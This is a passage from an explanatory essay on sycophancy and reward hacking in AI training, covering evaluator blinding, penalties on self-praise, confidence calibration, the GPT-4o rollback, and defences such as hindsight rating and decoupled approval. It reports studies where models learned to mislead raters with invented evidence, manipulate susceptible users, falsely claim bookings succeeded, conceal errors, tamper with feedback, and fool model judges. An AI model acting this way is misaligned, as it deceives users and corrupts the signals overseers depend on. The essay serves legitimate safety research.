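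Blinding is most reliable for quiz-like questions to which a developer has added an opinion, but many of these have an answer key, so a program could grade the answers instead of a rater. Blinding is more useful for factual questions without a key, where raters have to judge the content but the user's belief doesn't change what is true. For personal advice, the rewriter would often have to understand the situation as well as the rater does.

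Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an alternative that leaves the opinion visible. Their method labels each of the user's claims by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the matter is, so that the grader can distinguish appropriate agreement from sycophancy. The grader can still see the allergy, the difficult coworker and the request for a one-sided speech. But, like the penalty for agreement, the method depends on someone correctly deciding which claims are valid.

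## Removing the model's claims about its own answer

Even if the evaluator never learns what the user thinks, the model can influence the score through the claims it makes about its own answer. A developer can delete these claims before the evaluator reads the answer, or penalize them, but some of them are useful to the evaluator and the user.

### Four kinds of content

Suppose a user asks whether 221 is a prime number. The model's answer could contain four kinds of material that might persuade an evaluator:

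| Content | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of itself | "This is a complete and careful answer." | Remove |
| Marker of confidence | "I am certain that 221 is not prime." | Hide during grading, then score separately |
| Explanation | "It is enough to try the primes up to 13, because 17 × 17 is more than 221." | Keep |
| Checkable evidence | "13 × 17 = 221" | Keep |

The model could put the same praise above any answer, right or wrong, so the evaluator learns nothing from it. She doesn't have to trust the model about the multiplication, because she can do it herself. A word like "certain" is informative only if the model uses it more often when it is right. An explanation can help the evaluator find a mistake or make the mistake harder to notice, but it is often what the user wanted, so deleting it would leave her judging a different answer.

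Many sentences fit more than one row. "All the tests pass" is an assertion about the model's own work, but it becomes evidence if the model attaches the test results. "I suggest the train because you get seasick" explains a recommendation and also shows the evaluator how well it fits the request. In "this drug may cause drowsiness", "may" means that the drug makes some patients drowsy and not others, so an editor who deleted it as a hedge would make the sentence false.

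Readers treat an answer with no marker of confidence or doubt as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time, whether it opened with an expression of certainty or a plain "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Deleting "I am certain" therefore changes little for the reader, but deleting "I'm not sure" makes a doubtful answer seem confident.

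### Rules against praise

Developers have mostly penalized self-praise instead of deleting it. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model with about a trillion parameters, describes a training stage in which the model compares pairs of its own answers to open-ended requests. To prevent reward hacking, two of the rules for these comparisons bar an answer from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from including any sentence or clause that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfils the request. A sentence that simply describes the content is acceptable. The judging model may weigh the rules against its own preferences, so they limit its discretion less than a fixed formula would.

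For tasks with explicit instructions, the Kimi Team added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Such a claim can be verified only if the instruction is clear enough to test.

The Kimi Team concedes that its rules may favour answers that sound confident, even on ambiguous or subjective questions. It says the rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the rubric rewards a single decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation. The model may therefore overstate its certainty at times. Hedging does not appear in the text of either rule. The ban on self-assessment seems to have expanded to cover admissions of doubt, perhaps because both are statements about the answer rather than its subject.

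Huang and colleagues went further and used a veto, giving a score of zero to any answer that praised the question or itself. This filter is the rubric they wrote after finding reward hacking in their early training runs, and they consider creative and empathetic tasks especially vulnerable. A language model applies the filter as follows:

1. It reads the whole text and separates the main answer from any added comments.
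2. It isolates the first sentence.
3. It checks whether that sentence praises the user's question. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the field.
4. It looks for praise of the answer in three forms: a statement that "this response" or "the above content" has some good quality, a note at the end that commends the answer's completeness, structure or sources, and a bold label followed by a compliment to the answer.
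5. It reports whether it found each kind of praise and copies out the passage. If it found either kind, the answer scores zero, whatever its other merits.

Huang and colleagues credit the filter with steadier training, but they do not report two runs that differ only in the filter, so it is unclear whether the filter made the answers better as well as plainer. They also give no error rate for the language model that applies it. They call the filter deterministic, but deciding whether a comment is praise requires some judgment.

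The filter is deliberately narrow, which limits both its harm and its benefit. It shouldn't affect an honest "I'm not sure", because that doesn't praise the answer. But it may miss "I have checked every step twice", which doesn't clearly match any of the patterns, and it will miss "the answer is certainly 8", which matches none of them.

Penalizing praise has a different effect from hiding it. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers praise themselves, that all answers are otherwise equally good and score 1, and that the optimization strength is 2. If the evaluator adds 0.5 for praise, the share of such answers rises to about 23%. If someone deletes the praise before scoring, the share stays at 10%, because praise no longer affects the score. If the evaluator gives answers with praise a score of zero, the share falls to about 1.5%. A developer who also wants users to see less self-praise needs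 the penalty, but a useful answer that opens with "Good question" then scores no higher than a useless one.

### How evaluators respond to confidence

Tone probably influences raters more than self-praise, which is easy to recognize. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either cautiously or assertively, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who marked errors in the answers. The researchers then marked a sample of the answers themselves and found that crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive.

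The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, but the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The researchers were not unbiased judges, since they had designed the experiment, but they had more reason than the crowdworkers to check carefully.

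Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, as judged by different groups of raters. This doesn't show which causes which, and better answers may sound more assertive.

Zhou and colleagues found that raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty. They searched public collections of human comparisons, including one from Anthropic, for phrases expressing doubt or certainty. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. These differences are small, but a reward model trained on such collections showed a much clearer pattern. When it scored only the opening words of answers about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Deleting "I am certain" from answers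 would therefore do little about the bias against doubt, and might raise the answers' scores.

Numerical confidence has a similar effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. The test did not include a copy with no confidence score, so the result may reflect the same bias against doubt that Zhou and colleagues observed.

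Newer reward models still have this problem. When Fein and colleagues added a hedge to correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. A model trained with these reward models would often score higher by stating a falsehood plainly than by stating the truth with some doubt.

### Persuasive arguments

An answer without praise or confident phrases can still mislead through its arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers asked people to judge 250 outputs per task from each model, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program.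 The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after feedback training.

Training made people approve the outputs more often but hardly improved the outputs' correctness. The researchers also measured how often people accepted a wrong output, using only cases where both models were wrong:

| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
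|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model from judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges used the full three minutes for questions about both models' answers and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

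Training mostly changed the content of the outputs. Both question-answering models invented evidence, but people believed what the trained one invented. In one case, a judge cited its made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests that the judges wrote.

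None of this is self-praise, and a filter for opening compliments and self-evaluation would leave nearly all of it in place. Wen and colleagues didn't test such a filter, so this is an inference from their examples. The invented statistics also show that evaluators can check evidence only if they have the means and time.

It is less clear that ordinary feedback training produces this behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The trained model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, so there was little to reward except a plausible argument.

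Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. This time they used a newer language model that reasoned step by step, and they gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain, but the newer model or the reasoning must also have had some effect, because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

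*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers defending their design. They say that many companies also cut long texts in training, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from one reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents. That fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper didn't mention either restriction.

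The critique does not refute two of the original findings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their results don't contradict the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. They also didn't retrain the programming model, where the software had cut roughly a third of the prompts. Their results do undermine the claim that this outcome is typical. Wen and colleagues' own comparison also weakens that claim, since a model they trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

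The dispute suggests that, for blinding, what the evaluator can see matters more than which phrases an editor removes. Withholding the passage was also a form of restricted access, and it removed the only thing that could have exposed a false argument.

### Why users need honest doubt

The main objection to hiding confidence from the evaluator is that users benefit from honest expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a game about obscure capital cities. In each of 50 rounds, participants read an answer, decided whether to rely on it or look it up, and learned whether they had decided well. When right answers always came with certainty and wrong ones with doubt, participants decided correctly 97% of the time, although they knew almost none of the capitals.

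Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first twenty and made the right decision in only 86% of the rounds in which the wording was accurate. A third group saw five hesitant right answers instead and reached 98% in such rounds, so unwarranted confidence did more lasting damage than unwarranted hesitation. Each group had only 25 people, all in the United States, and the wording was nearly the only clue the game gave them.

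Real models did not use such phrases this reliably. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their confidence, 47% of the answers with expressions of certainty were wrong.

If the evaluator never sees expressions of doubt, a model gains nothing by learning when to use them, because a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model honestly says "I'm not sure" or claims "I'm certain". But this is a stronger objection to banning hedging than to blinding the evaluator. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested already give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Hiding the doubt would remove this penalty, while a ban like the Kimi Team's adds another.

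Fein and colleagues tried something close to blinding inside the reward model. They recorded its internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and subtracted that component whenever the model scored an answer. All five reward models then penalized hedging less, and their accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. Hedging still affected the corrected models' scores. Where a model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it still scored the direct version higher, but where it had ranked them wrongly, it now scored the hedged version higher.

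The same method worked less consistently on explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. For one reward model, the correlation between the label it preferred and whether it had identified the correct answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For two others, the full correction lowered the correlation, from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10, and only a half-strength correction preserved or improved it. Apparently, these two models' preference for confidence carried some information about correctness, and the full correction removed it.

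### Scoring confidence against the truth

A developer can reward the model for stating its confidence accurately, instead of ignoring what it states. Telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't seem to be enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models of the time questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them the penalty, and allowed them to abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 25, a model should answer only if it is more than 96% sure. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty, so as it grew they soon scored worse than if they had abstained every time.

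One of the training methods that Leng and colleagues propose begins with blinding. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer removes the confidence, obtains the reward r for the answer alone, and compares it with the running average of recent rewards, a. The final reward is

r + 2 × (r − a) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the average is 1. An answer that gets 2 is adjusted to 2.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, and to 1.2 if it stated 0.1. An answer that gets 0 is adjusted to −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and to 0.8 at 0.1, so the model does better by expressing doubt about it. Across six sets of questions, models trained with this method or a related one stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy than models trained with ordinary feedback did, and their accuracy was similar or better.

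The formula still rewards the model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of earning 1 more than the average and a 40% chance of earning 1 less. Its expected lead is 0.2, so stating more confidence always raises the expected reward, and the model does best by claiming complete certainty. The formula rewards the model for predicting whether an answer is better than average, but not for accurately estimating how likely that is.

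A squared-error penalty, also called the Brier score, removes this incentive. Let c be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (c − y)². For a model that is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is

0.6 × (1 − c)² + 0.4 × c² = 0.24 + (c − 0.6)²

Stating 60%, the model's true chance of being right, gives an average penalty of 0.24, the lowest possible. Stating either 95% or 25% raises the average penalty to about 0.36. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, even when a confident tone would have impressed people.

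If the penalty were used alone, a model could avoid it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) raises this worry about its own method, which combines the penalty with a reward for correctness. If a right answer earns 1 and the developer subtracts the penalty, a model that has a chance p of being right and states p as its confidence earns p² on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.36 on average and a deliberately wrong one earns 0, so the model still gains by finding the best answer it can.

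*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model with the reward 2cy − c², which is algebraically the same combination. Training sharply reduced the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, and the model gave fewer wrong answers with high confidence. Its accuracy also rose slightly. The same reward worked less well when the model stated its confidence as a whole number instead of a decimal.

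The paper also trained a model to signal uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, using a reward that treated different mistakes unequally. The model then flagged many more of its errors without giving worse answers. This reward needed more adjustment than the squared-error penalty. Some earlier versions made the model use the signal too often, and others did not make the signal useful.

Confidence is easier to score when stated as a number than in words. To train a model to write "I'm fairly sure", a developer has to decide what probability the phrase stands for, and readers may not agree with that choice. Zhou and colleagues found that people differed widely in how far they relied on phrases that fell between certainty and doubt.

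The penalty's greater limitation is that someone must know whether the answer was right. With an answer key, a program can supply y, so no evaluator reacts to the model's tone. Questions of taste or personal advice may have no correct value of y. If raters' verdicts stand in for the truth, the model does best by stating the chance that a rater will approve. People accepted as many as 70% of the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues studied. A model trained on those verdicts could learn to state 70% confidence in answers that are all false, and it would be perfectly calibrated to the raters' verdicts.

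## Separating the evaluator from the person being persuaded

Suppose a user describes his plan to leave his job and open a café. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant, and he presses the thumbs-up button. A developer who trains on that rating relies on the judgment of the person the answer flattered, who can't yet know whether the café will succeed. The developer can instead ask someone else to rate the answer, wait until the user knows how the plan turned out, or collect ratings on an answer he didn't receive.

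### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and three days later OpenAI began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the ratings.

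Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's other tests generally looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward, since both relied on the approval of the people the model's answers were meant to please.

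OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It later committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when users like the model, and giving more weight to expert testers. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback but did not describe the change.

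### What users' ratings reward

Developers have good reasons to want users' ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that expert raters who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. Working at Meta, they trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji from the user. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users:

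| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. With the largest weight on hearts, it sometimes said "bye" in every message to a user who was still writing. Its tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so hearts seem to have measured warmth much better than accuracy.

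The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert raters' choices. Han and colleagues found that this reward and the reward for hearts were generally positively correlated, so the fall in helpfulness may not mean that users and experts want different things. Some of the fall may have occurred because training on hearts left less room for improving helpfulness.

Users may also approve of answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found, in feedback from Claude.ai users, that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The paper suggests that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what people want, or that people may really want to defer to an AI system.

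### Training on susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when some users reward harmful answers. They used simulated users, since an experiment on real ones would have been costly and possibly unethical. The training worked as follows:

1. The model talks to users whom another language model simulates and whose satisfaction it rates.
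2. The researchers select the conversations with the best and worst ratings.
3. Training makes answers like those in the best conversations more likely and answers like those in the worst less likely.
4. The updated model talks to more users, and the process repeats.

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit. It told users it had booked a restaurant when the booking system had failed, and played down the danger of skipping medication after an organ transplant. It also endorsed extreme political views when users seemed to hold them.

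In these runs every simulated user was susceptible, meaning they could rate harmful answers highly. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible, and gave the model notes about each user's character. The model learned to treat the two groups differently. In one conversation, a user called Mateo admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife. The model praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

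The formula for optimized models helps explain why rarity did not protect these users. Suppose that the starting model encourages harmful plans in 10% of its answers, and that encouragement adds 2 to the reward from the 2% of users who are susceptible and subtracts 2 from everyone else's. If the model cannot tell users apart, encouragement lowers the average reward by 1.92, and training at an optimization strength of 1 reduces encouragement to about 1.6%. If the model can tell them apart, the same training reduces the rate to 1.5% for the other users but raises it to 45% for the susceptible ones. The overall rate would fall from 10% to about 2.4%, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the model had become safer.

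Standard tests gave similarly false reassurance in the experiment. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy conversations this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the harm harder to detect.

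They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking. After one failed attempt to get festival tickets, it did not mention the error and suggested that the user first find out whether subtitles tired him. In the therapy and political conversations, the vetoes removed most of the harmful examples, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

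A veto only partly separates the evaluator from the user. The judge can discard a conversation, but users' ratings still determine which of the remaining conversations training reinforces.

The experiments show that a small minority of susceptible users can be enough to teach a model to give harmful answers, if the model can recognize those users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harmful answers, so the experiments don't measure how common such users are.

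### Rating by a third party

If a stranger rates the answer the model gave Mateo, the model normally has no information about her. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. This resembles the experiment in China in which employees did not know which supervisor would evaluate them. The protection weakens if raters hold the conversations themselves, because their messages contain information about them that the model can use.

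A stranger also has no personal reason to enjoy the flattery, because she doesn't own the café or want to hear that shouting at her wife was justified.

Developers have long paid third-party raters to compare answers, and OpenAI has also used third-party rating specifically to reduce sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the scores as a reward in training. The card does not specify whether people or a model assigned the scores. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole improvement.

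OpenAI has also brought in outside experts. More than 90 physicians helped it write rubrics for long conversations, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on answers to people in distress. The company reports that this work reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80%. These experts had specialist knowledge and were also separate from the user, so it is hard to judge the effect of separation alone.

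An independent rater still reads the persuasive text. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the judges had no stake in the answers, but training the model still made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Similarly, a rater who sees only the conversation has no more reason than the user to doubt the false restaurant booking. She can catch the lie only if the developer also shows her the error message.

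She may also know less about what the user needed. The man with the café knows his savings, his experience and how much he dislikes his job, and may not have mentioned any of them. Li found a similar trade-off among grant reviewers, where those closest to a field were both better informed and more biased.

One compromise is to select conversations for a third party to examine based on users' ratings. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it may also mean the model told the user something true but unwelcome, so the third party would have to find out which before the rating affected training.

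### Rating after the consequences

A user who rates a conversation later can draw on facts he lacked during it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish between foresight, in which the evaluator predicts how useful the advice will be, and hindsight, in which the evaluator sees the result. A chatbot can make the prediction more favorable by creating false hopes about a television, for example, but this doesn't change how good the television is when the user evaluates it in hindsight.

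In their main test, a chatbot knows the features of three products and the user doesn't. The user's true utility is 0 if he buys nothing and −1 if his purchase lacks a feature he requires. If the purchase is suitable, his utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price he paid. For example, he gets 0.8 if he pays $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $800.

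Suppose the user needs an 8K screen and no television in the shop has one. If the chatbot admits this, he buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If it lies and he believes he has found the cheapest suitable television, he expects a utility of 1 but gets −1. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth if he rates the chatbot immediately, based on his expectations, but lower if he rates it based on the result.

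Waiting for real consequences can be slow, and exposing people to bad advice can be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences:

1. The chatbot advises a simulated user, who decides whether to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the required feature.
3. The evaluator, also a language model in their training runs, sees the outcome and compares the chatbot's service with another example.
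4. Training favours the service that the evaluator preferred in hindsight.

The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot has no incentive to cause them as long as the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. If the simulator relied on the chatbot's claim that a television had an 8K screen, the chatbot would again have an incentive to lie.

With immediate ratings, simulated users became more satisfied during training while their true utility fell. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people:

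| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. A developer with only the immediate ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its users. However, the setting was artificial, because participants chose from a few set questions, received prepared answers and did not spend their own money. The benefit for sycophancy in general was also small. On a separate test where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

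Hindsight partly resolves the objection to third-party rating. The evaluator can compare the conversation's claims with an outcome, and learn from it some of what she didn't know about the user's needs. This works well when a purchase either has a feature or lacks it. It works less well for the café, because the café may take years to fail and nobody will know how the owner's life would have gone if he had kept his job.

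The outcome may also reveal only one kind of mistake. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings could not show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

A short delay can even make ratings worse. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a transplant patient skipped his medication on the chatbot's advice and reported feeling free and liberated. Ratings given after a short delay in this setting rewarded the chatbot for such advice, because the user had enjoyed the immediate effect and had not yet been harmed.

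Simulated hindsight remains a research proposal, but some companies measure what happens after an answer. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tracks whether the code its model writes stays in the user's codebase. It reported a 2.28% improvement on this measure after training on real use. The measure captures more than the user's first impression, though he may keep faulty code because he hasn't noticed the fault. OpenAI also plans to give weight to long-term satisfaction, but this is a weaker check than a known outcome because a user who never discovers that an answer was wrong can remain satisfied with it.

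### Rating an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider agents that can interfere with their own feedback. In ordinary training, the agent acts and then receives a score for that action. If the action has altered the scoring mechanism, the altered score reinforces it. Decoupled approval breaks this link:

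1. The agent draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both.
2. It carries out one of them, the taken action.
3. A supervisor scores the other, the query action, according to how good it would be in the same situation.
4. Training makes the query action more or less likely, depending on the score.

For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which deserves a score of 1, or to press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever score the supervisor gives next. These are the average scores that reach the training procedure:

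| Action | Deserved score | Ordinary training | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Press the button | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Ordinary training favours pressing the button. Under decoupled approval, the agent presses it half the time whichever action the supervisor is scoring, so both scores rise by 2.5 on average. Work still scores 1 point higher, as it should, and only this difference affects the average direction of training. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without interference.

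The proof makes the strong assumptions that the supervisor judges actions accurately, including their long-term consequences, and that interference adds the same amount to the score of every possible query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many real situations violate the second assumption, because an action may raise the score only for queries about that same action. They call such actions self-aggrandizing. Decoupling can also make the supervisor's job harder, since she has to imagine the results of an action that never happened.

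The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Feedback to the agent was recorded as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could change its score by moving them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the taken action | 18% | 13.4 |
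| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an agent it had not seen, but the agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks in a way the detector missed. Most of the improvement came from approval, which removed the agent's reason to plan ahead for chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it. The supervisor in these tests was a program that had learned from the true rewards, so the results don't show how well people could supervise.

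In a chatbot, decoupled approval could mean sending a user one reply and asking him to rate another. If a compliment in the first reply put him in a good mood and made him rate everything a point higher, the effect would cancel out. But he has to read the second reply to rate it, and that reply can flatter or persuade him too. A robot's supervisor, by contrast, can evaluate a proposal to move the blocks without anyone moving them.

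The reply a user receives can also change his beliefs, leading him to score other replies higher when they agree with it. Suppose a chatbot says in 70% of its replies that a square pyramid has 7 edges, and correctly says 8 in the rest. Users who hadn't been influenced by a reply would score the correct answer 0.3 points higher. But a user who has just read one reply adds 1 point to any other reply that agrees with it. On average this adds 0.7 points to the wrong answer and only 0.3 to the right one, so the wrong answer scores 0.1 points higher. The bias favours whichever answer the model already gives most often.

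Decoupled approval is still a proposal for chatbots, and none of the company accounts of training on user feedback describes using it. A developer could avoid the bias in the pyramid example by showing the second reply to someone who hasn't read the first. But that person would be an ordinary third-party rater and could still fall for any persuasion in the second reply.

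## Model judges in place of human raters

An outside rater has no personal stake in the answers she rates, but a persuasive one can still mislead her. A developer can replace her with a model judge, which is cheap and might also be harder to influence.

### The case for substitution

A model judge doesn't tire. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), judges scored more than a million answers in training runs of about 120 hours. At three minutes an answer, one person would need about 30 years of full-time work to read as many.

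The developer also controls what information the judge receives. The judge sees only the text in its prompt, so the developer can leave out the user's opinion, which a human rater can't forget after reading it. The judge gets the same instruction for every answer and has no personal stake in the result. Powell's managers seek something similar when they give decisions to people who follow rules strictly.

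A developer can also test a judge on answers of known quality and fix it before using it in training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with people on 500 answers to reasoning questions. The judges could see the correct answers. Their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B.

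However, a judge given one instruction may not apply one standard. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a judge's overall verdict can be explained by its written criteria, and found that judges deviate from their rubrics.

The argument also requires that a model judge be harder to sway than the human rater it replaces. The judge has to resist anything the trained model can produce, not just ordinary answers, because training will reinforce whatever sways it.

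### Weaknesses learned from raters

Replacing human raters with a model judge doesn't remove the raters' influence. A reward model learns from raters' choices, so it can also learn their weaknesses, sometimes in a stronger form, as Zhou and colleagues found with the bias against expressions of uncertainty. A chat model prompted to act as a judge has usually been through preference training too.

An answer can sway a model judge by claiming to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge gave such answers high rubric scores. The researchers flagged these answers and graded them again, telling the judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. Generous grading also weakens the training signal. At step 600 of one run, all eight answers received full rubric credit for 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric gave no way to rank them.

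Model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 mathematics problems in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some model judges err the other way, such as a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

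These rates can change as the trained model improves. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without a reference answer caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Errors a person would hardly make

Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges ten responses with no content at all, on five sets of reasoning questions. Any acceptance was an error. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one set:

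| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

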